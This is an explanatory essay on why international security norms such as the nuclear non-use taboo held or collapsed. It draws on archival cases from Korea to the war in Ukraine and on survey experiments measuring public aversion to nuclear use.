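# Security norms that held under high stakes, norms that collapsed, and what they suggest for AI

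## What it means for a security norm to hold

States have tried for well over a century to limit weapons and violence, with uneven results. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although nuclear-armed states have since fought many wars and lost some. Limits on submarine attacks collapsed quickly in the Second World War. A 1936 agreement, which Britain and Germany had both accepted, forbade submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe. A German submarine torpedoed the British liner Athenia without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, and within a year both navies were sinking merchant ships on sight in some waters.

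Political scientists call such limits norms, and since the late 1980s they have argued over why some hold under pressure and others collapse. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because governments and companies are proposing similar limits on it. "Holding" needs a careful definition, because a state can follow a rule for unrelated reasons, and a rule that states often break can still matter a good deal.

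### The basic terms

A *norm* is a shared expectation about what a given kind of actor should or should not do, whether or not any law contains it. This is close to the definition in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the starting point for much later research, which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The "should" separates a norm from a habit, and anyone who breaks a norm can expect disapproval, or at least a demand for an explanation. The rule that armies spare medical personnel is a norm in this sense. Finnemore and Sikkink trace it to the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Others use the word less strictly, and *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) criticizes scholars of international relations for now rarely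 defining it.

A *taboo* is a norm so strong that leaders normally do not consider the forbidden act an option. The standard example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American decision makers once found some battlefield uses of the bomb plausible, and that these have become "practically unthinkable". *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) explains how this happened. A *moratorium* is a much weaker norm, a declared pause in an activity that a state can end by its own decision. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons under a moratorium in 1958 and resumed in 1961 without breaking any treaty.

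*Compliance* means behaviour that matches the norm, whatever the reason for it. Switzerland, for example, complies with the rules on submarine warfare because it has no submarines. *Robustness* is how well a norm keeps its acceptance and its effect on behaviour when somebody challenges or breaks it. The norm against chemical weapons was seriously weakened in the 1980s, when Iraq used poison gas against Iran and few governments did much about it. But the norm still shaped what governments did after the Gulf War of 1991, when states imposed near-universal sanctions on Iraq and sent inspectors to search out its chemical and biological weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink hold that the written rules on those weapons were essential to coordinating the effort.

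*Internalization*, finally, means that a norm becomes part of an actor's own law, training and habits, so that the actor follows it without outside pressure. An army has internalized the protection of medics when its manuals contain the rule and its recruits learn it as part of the job. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, this is the last stage of a "life cycle". Campaigners first persuade a handful of states. Once roughly a third of all states have adopted the norm, the rest follow much faster, partly because governments want to belong and to look respectable. Then people stop debating the norm in public. Finnemore and Sikkink's best numbers are for women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted between 1848 and 1930 and some forty-eight more adopted in the next twenty years.

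Later studies have challenged the view that settled norms last. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, cite several in which norms that had seemed settled, including the ban on torture, appear to be eroding.

### Why compliance proves little

A state that could carry out a forbidden act may refrain because its leaders fear retaliation, because the act would gain them nothing that a permitted weapon could not, or because they think it is wrong. Only the last reason involves a norm, but the behaviour is the same in every case, so counting violations cannot show which reason applies. Restraint based on fear should end when the other side loses its ability to strike back, and restraint based on uselessness should end when somebody invents a better version of the weapon.

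Cabinet minutes, military memoranda and diaries are the most direct evidence of whether a norm held, because they can show that somebody raised the option, that somebody else rejected it, and why. Public statements are more limited evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the American explanation of why the United States had to keep using landmines in Korea. They argue that the United States would have had nothing to explain if no norm against mines had been emerging. A public justification like this shows that officials knew about the expectation, but historians need the private record to judge whether it influenced them.

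A fully internalized norm leaves few traces in the record, because nobody proposes the forbidden act and so nobody has to argue against it. If the record never mentions an act, the act may have been taboo, or it may have been too pointless to discuss.

Cases in which the opponent could not retaliate in kind make it easier to tell a norm from deterrence. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of 1949, and it later fought several opponents that had no nuclear weapons. This is one reason Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls deterrence, the usual explanation of non-use, "either wrong or incomplete". Such cases rarely rule out deterrence completely, because an opponent without the weapon may have an ally who has it, and leaders can fear a response years later, when the other side has caught up.

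Cases in which the act would have helped can test whether people held back only because it was useless. The test depends on what planners believed at the time, since a weapon that looks pointless in hindsight may have looked decisive to them. Tannenwald's observation that some American officials once took battlefield nuclear use seriously counts against the idea that the bomb was always militarily worthless. It does not settle why they stopped considering it. Conventional weapons became far more accurate over the same decades, and that alone would have made nuclear weapons less tempting.

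| Reason for restraint | What private records should contain | If nobody can retaliate | If the act would clearly help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Estimates of the enemy's response | The state acts, provided it sees a gain | The state holds back only while the threat lasts |
| The act is useless | Estimates of low military effect | The state still holds back | The state acts, unless it fears the response |
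| The act is wrong | Objections of principle, or silence | The state still holds back | The state still holds back |

A leader may have no moral objection to a weapon but refrain from using it because doing so would probably horrify allies and voters. Like fear of retaliation, this is a calculation about consequences, but these consequences exist only because other people think the act is wrong. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, similarly allow that support for the law against atrocities can be sincere or strategic, and that states repeat the rules partly because almost nobody wants to seem sympathetic to genocide. It seems right to attribute the leader's restraint to a norm, though it is probably more fragile than restraint based on conviction, since it depends on other people actually reacting with outrage.

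### How scholars measure the strength of a norm

Researchers who ask how strong a norm is often reach opposite answers. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, connect the competing conclusions to what each researcher looks at: the legal form of the norm, what states do, or how widely they agree. According to Simmons and Jo, the field has been moving towards a combination of the rules on paper, the behaviour of states and the social response when somebody breaks the rule. (The political scientist Jeffrey Legro had worked with three measures of his own in *Which norms matter?* (1997): how specific a norm is, how long it has lasted and how widely states accept it.)

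Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish accepting a norm from complying with it. A norm gets its force mainly from the people it addresses, who accept that it binds them, and only secondarily from enforcement. A single violation need not damage it, but constant violation will, because people stop trusting that others feel bound. For a norm to hold, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann therefore require both comparatively high compliance and a community that still describes breaches as breaches. A norm is eroding when breaches become common and nobody calls them breaches any more.

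Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also separate two kinds of dispute. Governments may disagree about whether a norm covers a given situation or what it requires there. This is normal, since no drafter foresees every case, and it often makes the norm more precise. Or governments may attack the norm itself, arguing that nobody should be bound by it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect only the second kind to do lasting harm. Their example is the ban on commercial whaling, where the argument moved from how to apply the ban to whether there should be one. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) extends the comparison to six cases, including the torture ban, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, and comes to much the same conclusion.

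The distinction is useful, but a determined government can exploit it. For example, it could redefine torture to exclude its own interrogation methods while formally leaving the ban unchanged.

Simmons and Jo look instead at who supports the norm. They argue that treaties and United Nations resolutions are a poor guide on their own, because states sign for many reasons and a resolution may record a compromise that satisfied nobody. They ask whether support comes from states with different cultures and interests, and also from international organisations, ordinary citizens and even rebel groups. Part of their reasoning comes from finance, where investors spread money over assets that do not all fall at once. Similarly, a norm is safer when its supporters do not all face the same temptation at the same time. If only neighbouring countries exposed to violent rebellion backed the law on war crimes,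 one wave of rebellions could make them all drop it. Simmons and Jo find that the core idea of international criminal law, that individuals must answer for atrocities, has robust support, while the dispute over where and how to apply it may be growing.

It is less clear how far this applies to weapons. Simmons and Jo say that diversity counts for less where a norm mainly concerns a small set of actors, and nuclear use is an extreme instance because only nine states have the weapon. Disapproval from the other 180 or so has some value, but it requires little sacrifice from them and cannot make up for a change of mind in Washington or Moscow. Finnemore and Sikkink's concept of a "critical state", one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, fits better here. For most security norms, a few critical states accepting a real sacrifice is better evidence that the norm holds than a long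 list of signatures.

The response to a violation may be the most revealing evidence of whether a norm holds. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that American torture might even strengthen the ban on torture if the United States presents its conduct as a valid exception to a rule it accepts, or if other states condemn it. Whose reaction counts is disputed. *death to norms* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, criticizes a study that relied on the apathy of the American public. It argues that the reaction of other states is the proper indicator, because the torture norm is part of how states define themselves to one another.

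Reactions are also hard to interpret. Other governments may keep quiet because they approve, because they do not care, or because the violator is too powerful to criticize. And if nobody has violated a norm, there are no reactions to study. Nobody can observe how the world would respond to a nuclear attack today, so this evidence is missing for the most famous security norm, the one against using nuclear weapons.

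Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, deny that compliance is the best way to tell whether a norm is under challenge. They reject talk of "norm death" because it treats each norm as a separate object, when norms sit inside larger structures. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018) compares the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to the wider system against the spread of nuclear weapons, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which has no such system around it. The results suggest that a surrounding structure can help a group of norms last even when states are challenging one of them. Attention to these structures is a fair correction to studies that declare a norm dead after every scandal, but taken too far, it would make failure almost impossible to observe. The rule on submarines remained law throughout the Second World War, but it did not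 protect the crews of merchant ships.

### Why the failures belong in the comparison

Early research on norms focused on norms that had worked. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that this was because most scholars of international relations doubted that ideas had any independent effect on states, and norm researchers were eager to show that they did. A success story was enough for that, but we cannot tell from one why the norm succeeded. Even if every norm that lasted had a treaty behind it, we could not conclude that treaties make norms last, because the submarine rule also had a treaty behind it and collapsed.

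Finnemore and Sikkink compare two norms from outside the military field. The campaign for women's suffrage succeeded across the world. A similar and powerful campaign against alcohol, run by many of the same people, never reached the point at which other states joined in of their own accord. The campaigners' skill therefore seems insufficient to explain the success of suffrage, though someone who studied only suffrage might have thought it was enough. Finnemore and Sikkink look instead to the content of the two norms.

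A judgment that a norm has held is also provisional. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up a whole class of land-based missiles. An observer in 2010 would very likely have listed the treaty among the norms that held, but it ended in 2019. Some norms have never faced a serious test, and these count as neither held nor collapsed.

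Comparing norms that held with norms that collapsed cannot work like a controlled experiment, because there are perhaps a dozen well-documented cases, they differ in many ways at once, and most involve the same few great powers. The comparison can still rule out explanations, which a list of successes cannot do. The three main candidate explanations for why a norm holds are a bright line, visibility, and low marginal military value. A bright line is a limit stated so simply that almost any act falls clearly on one side of it. Visibility is how likely others are to detect a violation and be able to prove who committed it. Low marginal military value means that a state gains little by breaking the norm, compared with the best permitted alternative.

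## The non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

American presidents and their advisers discussed using nuclear weapons in several wars, and historians can now read much of what they said. This makes it easier to study the reasoning of decision-makers for this norm than for most. Tannenwald built her account on American archives because the United States has considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other nuclear power.

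Part of her case rests on the restraint of nuclear states towards opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands in 1982 with conventional weapons only. States without the bomb have also attacked states that had it, as China did in Korea in 1950 and Argentina did in the Falklands, and their leaders may have expected that it would not be used. She argues that the overall pattern makes no sense without a norm, but she does not say that the norm explains most cases of restraint, so her claim is narrower than the word "taboo" suggests.

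### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

In August 1945 few people in Washington thought of the atomic bomb as a special kind of weapon. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, roughly as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. The handful of officials with moral doubts had to make the case against using the bomb, and they had little success.

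Poison gas offered a precedent for not using nuclear weapons. Armies had used it heavily in the First World War but not on the battlefields of Europe in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists, suggested that public disapproval might one day make the bomb unusable too. The comparison worried the US government. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department played down the evidence, apparently in part to keep people from classing the bomb with gas.

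President Truman helped to set the bomb apart from other weapons, whether or not he intended to. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission rather than the military. That year the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons and lethal chemical and biological ones. Vannevar Bush, the engineer and American official who wrote the 1946 phrase, later said he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

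According to Tannenwald, the people who stigmatised nuclear weapons mostly did so against the wishes of the American government. The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on nuclear use, which would have weakened it less than the United States because it had the larger conventional army. In 1950 a communist-led peace organisation collected 500 million signatures for a ban. Washington called this propaganda, and much of it was, but it matched what many people already felt. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, fear of radioactive fallout led to a mass movement in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Scientists and peace groups taught the public that the bomb poisoned people as well as blowing them up, which made it seem more like poison gas. From 1961 the non-aligned states used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions calling for a ban on use.

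President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to have nuclear weapons treated like any other weapon. In October 1953 their administration adopted a policy of treating them "as available for use as other munitions". The following year NATO accepted that it might use small battlefield nuclear weapons first. Dulles spent about five years arguing in public against what he called a "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional arms. His argument had some merit, since a small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional raid. But by 1958 Eisenhower conceded to Dulles that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy.

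The economist Thomas Schelling and others have argued that the bright line of "no nuclear weapons at all" is simply the clearest place to stop, so anyone looking for a limit would settle on it. Tannenwald accepts part of this, but replies that people had to draw the line and defend it before it could look obvious. The dispute over the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978 supports her view. The bomb was small, with reduced blast and more radiation, and on some readings of just war theory it was less objectionable than the warheads already in the arsenal. Protesters opposed it because it would make nuclear war look easier to start, and President Carter shelved it. A simple line therefore seems to have been necessary, but people also had to be willing to defend it. Chance also played a part. Tannenwald concedes that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

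Governments later wrote parts of the norm into agreements. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce the bomb. No treaty that the nuclear powers have joined bans nuclear use in general.

### How a norm could restrain a president

American officials showed both calculated and principled restraint, sometimes within a few years of each other. Eisenhower saw nothing wrong with a tactical nuclear strike but had to consider public opinion, while several senior officials in the 1960s thought such a strike would be wrong.

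Tannenwald also describes a change in who had to justify themselves. In 1945 it was the people who opposed using the bomb, and by the 1960s it was anyone who wanted even to study its use. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who complained about the taboo and wanted to be rid of it, because they had little reason to invent an obstacle to their own plans.

The norm may also have made other kinds of destruction look acceptable by concentrating horror on nuclear weapons. Tannenwald finds this effect most clearly in the Gulf War.

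### Korea, 1950 to 1953

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force in late November 1950, and the American-led army faced possible defeat. Truman's advisers discussed atomic strikes on and off for months. Possible targets included enemy troops and, if the war spread, air bases in Manchuria.

American military leaders disagreed about what the bomb would achieve in Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought the United States had too few bombs to use any outside Europe and that Korea had few useful targets. They also feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other generals were sure there were good targets. In March 1951, a research group told the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, that there were many, but that hardly any troops had trained for nuclear war. Exercises that autumn confirmed that it was hard to find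 large groups of enemy soldiers in time to hit them.

In the Korean War, concern about opinion abroad restrained American leaders more than fear of nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but had little ability to strike the United States, and American leaders thought it would avoid a world war for the time being. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would do serious harm even if the military results matched those of ordinary bombs. On 30 November Truman told reporters that its use was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) points out that this was untrue, but Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb.

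During the Korean War, some advisers wanted to destroy a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief of staff dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on it and barely damaged it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later said that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Both accounts are recollections from years later, when non-use already looked wise, and the documents of 1950 focus more on allies and Asian opinion than on conscience. Truman did not rule out nuclear weapons entirely. In April 1951 he authorized General Ridgway, who had replaced MacArthur, to answer a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea with an atomic strike.

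Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to end the Korean War quickly, and by then the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons seven times that spring. Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target and insisted that the bomb was "simply another weapon in our arsenal". He also agreed with Dulles that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on it. On 31 March Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

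Even so, in May the NSC approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China if peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hit them with tactical atomic weapons. China accepted the armistice terms a few weeks later, so nobody had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald treats the outcome as partly luck and argues that the taboo gained time by preventing casual use of the bomb. That seems fair, but a norm that only delays an attack is weaker than a taboo.

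### Vietnam

The United States lost a long and humiliating war in Vietnam to a country without nuclear weapons, and never used its own. It had plenty of warheads by then, and North Vietnam had ports, bridges, railways and airfields as targets. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later judged that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed these, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs thought nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese invasion.

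The military case for using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia was weaker than this suggests. In 1967 four scientists, among them the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied the tactical use of nuclear weapons there for the US government. They concluded that it would bring no decisive advantage even if the other side did not retaliate in kind. If the Soviet Union or China gave the North Vietnamese tactical nuclear weapons, American bases and ports would be much better targets than guerrillas in a forest.

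North Vietnam could not retaliate against a nuclear strike. Its allies could, but Bundy recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had counted for very little. Washington worried instead that a strike, or an invasion of the North, would bring China into the war, and that the United States might then have to use nuclear weapons on a much larger scale. Military and civilian officials disagreed bitterly about how likely this was.

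Johnson's senior officials also thought nuclear use was wrong. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote that he would never have taken part in an order to use them first, except possibly against a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. These private positions contradicted official American strategy, which at the time depended on the threat of first use.

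The physicist Samuel Cohen ran into this attitude in 1965, when he described some unusual designs to State Department planners. In one of them a nuclear explosion would have had only conventional effects on the target, and in another the explosion itself would have taken place inside the United States. His audience rejected every version. He concluded that the kind of explosive and the place made no difference, because the taboo was on setting off a nuclear device in anger at all. This is unusually good evidence that people were defending the category itself. (It comes from a frustrated salesman of tactical weapons, who may have put his failure down to prejudice too readily.)

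Johnson's government came closest to using nuclear weapons in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged American marines at Khe Sanh. General Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington closed it down for fear of a leak, but rumours spread anyway, and Johnson repeatedly asked the generals to assure him that conventional forces were enough. In March a group of elder statesmen advising him recorded that nuclear use was "unthinkable", though there is no sign that they had discussed it.

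Richard Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up a plan for a huge escalation against North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook. It included possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes along the enemy's supply route, and a separate, even more secret study examined strikes on the railway lines to China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after mass protests in October, and in his memoirs he blamed the furor over the war. The evidence of how seriously the government considered using nuclear weapons is poor. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered them as a way to end the war, but Kissinger publicly denied that the government ever had. If Nixon's account is right, he is the clearest example of a leader restrained by other people's beliefs rather than his own.

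### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and no nuclear power was going to use one on its behalf. It did have chemical weapons, and American planners examined nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq launched such an attack. Secretary of State James Baker left the Iraqis uncertain about Bush's decision through what he called "calculated ambiguity", while ships in the region carried almost a thousand American and allied nuclear weapons.

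Tannenwald thinks the desert in the 1991 Gulf War offered very favourable conditions for small nuclear weapons, with massed troops, buried bunkers and few civilians nearby. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, "Let's not even think about nukes", but had his staff study the matter when Cheney asked. Powell came to a different view from Tannenwald's, reporting in his memoirs that it would have taken a considerable number of weapons to do serious damage to one armoured division spread out in the desert.

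Other officials spoke in moral terms. John Sununu, Bush's conservative chief of staff, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that". But the coalition was winning comfortably without nuclear weapons, so officials had little temptation to use them. The war is better evidence of what officials took for granted than of what they would have done in a desperate position.

The same officials approved highly destructive conventional attacks. Coalition aircraft dropped about 250,000 tons of bombs in forty-three days and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Tannenwald links very large numbers of civilian deaths to the disease and shortages that followed. Near the end of the war, the coalition also used fuel-air explosives, whose effects military officials compared to a small nuclear blast.

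### Deterrence, reputation and the shortage of targets

Deterrence is the most convincing explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when both could expect a devastating reply. The Gulf War is the hardest case for it to explain, because nobody could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Defenders of deterrence can answer that the United States did not need nuclear weapons there, and that using them in Vietnam risked a wider war. Both answers are plausible. A single explanation that covered every war would be more satisfying, but leaders in 1950, 1968 and 1991 may have had different reasons.

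Paul (2009), in *The tradition of non-use of nuclear weapons*, proposes something weaker than a taboo. As The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes his argument, the consequences of nuclear use are so horrendous that a state would badly damage its reputation by causing them, so states deter themselves. Repeated restraint then becomes a tradition. This account fits Eisenhower and Nixon at least as well as the idea of a taboo does, since neither thought that nuclear use was wrong in itself. It fits McNamara less well, since he insisted in 1997 that the decision in Vietnam had nothing to do with what the world might have thought. Tannenwald finds that implausible as a complete account, and she is probably right, but reputation alone does not easily explain the private vows of McNamara and Rusk.

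The 1967 study and Powell's memoirs support the view that good targets were rare. Truman's refusal to bomb the Yalu dam is the hardest case to reconcile with it, because the target was obvious and the air force had shown that conventional bombs did not work. American aircraft did bomb hydroelectric plants on the river with conventional weapons in 1952. Tannenwald adds that in Korea the officers who favoured nuclear use saw suitable targets and those who opposed it saw none, with hardly any exceptions. Truman's dislike of the bomb had also slowed the planning and training that would have made battlefield use practical. If so, the low military value of nuclear weapons was partly a product of the norm, and we cannot treat the two as separate causes. The 1967 scientists and Powell may also have been hostile to nuclear use from the start.

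The evidence hardest for the taboo account to explain is the plan of May 1953 and the fact that nuclear states still train to use these weapons. Tannenwald answers that a prohibition usually grows by making exceptions harder to justify, and that nuclear use has become unthinkable for almost every purpose except last resort. The evidence for a taboo is thinner outside the United States. She cites the historian Avner Cohen, who found that moral inhibition as well as prudence held Israeli leaders back in the wars of 1967 and 1973. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are much weaker than India's, rejected India's offer of a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

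*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article in the journal International Organization, criticizes sorting explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" because this hides the different ways leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Korean record supports this criticism, since Dulles was weighing the practical consequences of other people's moral views. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among the American public.

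### Russian threats and the war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences they had never seen. Three days later he publicly ordered Russia's nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. The United States postponed a missile test and did not raise its own alert level. In *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, MacDonald (2022) took this response as some evidence that the taboo on nuclear use was durable. She also argued that threats weaken the taboo without breaking it, by making nuclear use sound like something a leader might reasonably consider.

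The more dangerous period came that autumn, when Ukrainian forces were retaking territory. On 21 September Putin said that Russia would use all means at its disposal to defend its territorial integrity, and that this was "not a bluff". On 30 September he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said in the same speech that the United States had set a precedent by bombing Japan. The annexation allowed Moscow to describe a Ukrainian advance in these regions as an attack on Russia.

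American officials took the risk of Russian nuclear use seriously. President Biden said in October 2022 that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said publicly in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of tactical nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. Washington warned Moscow of "catastrophic consequences" without saying publicly what they would be, and Burns met his Russian counterpart in Ankara that November to repeat the warning.

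China and India, which had refused to join Western sanctions, also spoke out against using nuclear weapons. In October 2022 India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to the nuclear option. In November President Xi Jinping said, during a visit by the German chancellor, that the world should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Later that month the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia badly needed trade with China and India, so it risked more by ignoring their disapproval than by ignoring the West's.

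Putin said in late October that a nuclear strike in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows what influenced him. Ukrainian troops were too spread out to make good targets, and the United States was threatening a severe response. The episode is therefore consistent with three explanations: deterrence, Paul's reputational account and the lack of good targets. It offers less direct support for a moral taboo among Russian leaders, although the Chinese and Indian reactions are hard to explain unless other governments see nuclear use as different in kind from other military action.

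Russia has continued to make nuclear threats. In November 2024 it revised its doctrine to allow it to treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear state as a joint attack. But it did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops occupied part of its Kursk region from August 2024.

In 2005 Tannenwald listed developments that could unravel the taboo, including serious challenges to the NPT, new roles for nuclear weapons in military doctrine, and reliance on nuclear threats as a tool of policy. Most of these are now happening. *From Hiroshima to Ukraine*, a November 2025 essay in E-International Relations, adds President Trump's announcement in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing. It also argues that the absence of nuclear use under such strain suggests that both the taboo and deterrence still have some force. The NPT's review conferences of 2015 and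 2022 both ended without an agreed document. *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo* (Hoekema 2026), a comment for the 2026 conference, described the treaty as being in "survival mode" and reported a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons, a change Dulles would have welcomed. Hoekema campaigns for disarmament and offers this as an impression, without data.

### How to answer a first use

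If a state used a small nuclear weapon on a battlefield, governments that wanted to punish it would have to choose between a nuclear and a non-nuclear response. Their choice would affect both deterrence and the norm of non-use.

Supporters of a nuclear reprisal argue that deterrence depends on the first user ending up worse off. If the attacker gains ground and nobody responds with nuclear weapons, other nuclear states may conclude that a small strike is worthwhile. Countries that rely on American protection may also decide that they need bombs of their own. The spread of nuclear weapons would damage the norm of non-use too, so supporters can also defend reprisal as a way to protect the norm. A reprisal would not break the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, which is a prohibition on using nuclear weapons first.

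In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, however, Tannenwald argues against answering a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. She draws on the political scientist Ward Thomas, who describes norms that last only until one side breaks them, after which the other feels free to do the same. She thinks the nuclear taboo is different because one state's violation does not give others permission to break it. If an outcast government used a nuclear weapon against American troops or allies, a conventional reply would preserve the idea that only barbarians use nuclear weapons. She adds that superior conventional forces make this easier for the United States.

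Tannenwald does not claim that the nuclear taboo would survive a violation by itself. The incest taboo persists despite regular violations because most stay hidden and millions of people still observe it. A nuclear attack would be public, and the small society of states would have few ways to contain the damage. Governments could treat a strike by terrorists or an isolated regime as an aberration, and might end up more opposed to the bomb than before, but that would be much harder after a deliberate strike by a major power. Schelling warned in the 1950s that even limited use could set a precedent. Tannenwald therefore calls for "extremely strong measures" after any violation, but does not specify them.

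The two sides disagree mainly about whether conventional retaliation can be severe enough to deter nuclear use. If it can, a nuclear reprisal would add little deterrence and would make nuclear use seem more normal. If Russia had used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the United States could probably have destroyed much of the Russian force there with conventional weapons. But that would have meant open war with a state that had just used nuclear weapons, so conventional retaliation would also have risked escalation. Governments without conventional superiority have fewer options. India has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its 2003 doctrine also promises massive nuclear retaliation against anyone who uses them on India.

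## How strong the nuclear taboo is in surveys, experiments and war games

The archives show how a few officials reasoned in a few crises, and historians cannot rerun a crisis with one fact changed. Political scientists have therefore tried to measure attitudes to nuclear use by experiment, at first on the general public and more recently on people who work in government. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) count about ninety academic articles on the subject in ten years, more than 40 per cent of which relied mainly on surveys.

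### How a survey experiment works

Researchers write several versions of a short scenario that differ in one fact, such as how likely a nuclear strike is to succeed compared with a conventional one, and randomly assign each respondent to read one version. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike in age, politics and everything else, so if one group supports the strike much more than another, the altered fact is almost certainly the reason.

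The method is good at measuring differences between groups. It is much worse at estimating overall support for a nuclear strike, which also depends on what every version of the scenario shares: who the enemy is, what he has done, and which options are left out. Critics of these studies mostly dispute the estimates of overall support.

If the public sees nuclear weapons as taboo and doesn't consider using them an option, support for a nuclear strike should be much the same whether it would be highly effective militarily or only fairly effective.

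### The laboratory in Syria

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the strength of the nuclear taboo among Americans in *Atomic Aversion*. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was developing a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version. When both strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did.

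Four in five people rejected the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, but many of them dropped their objection when it did. If governments behave the same way, the norm would hold mainly when they have little to gain by breaking it.

Respondents who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press and his colleagues rightly treat this as a calculation about consequences, but a precedent only matters if other governments currently recognize a limit that an American strike would remove. The answer therefore fits Paul's idea of a tradition of non-use fairly well, and it suggests that respondents knew about the norm even if they did not think nuclear weapons were wrong in themselves.

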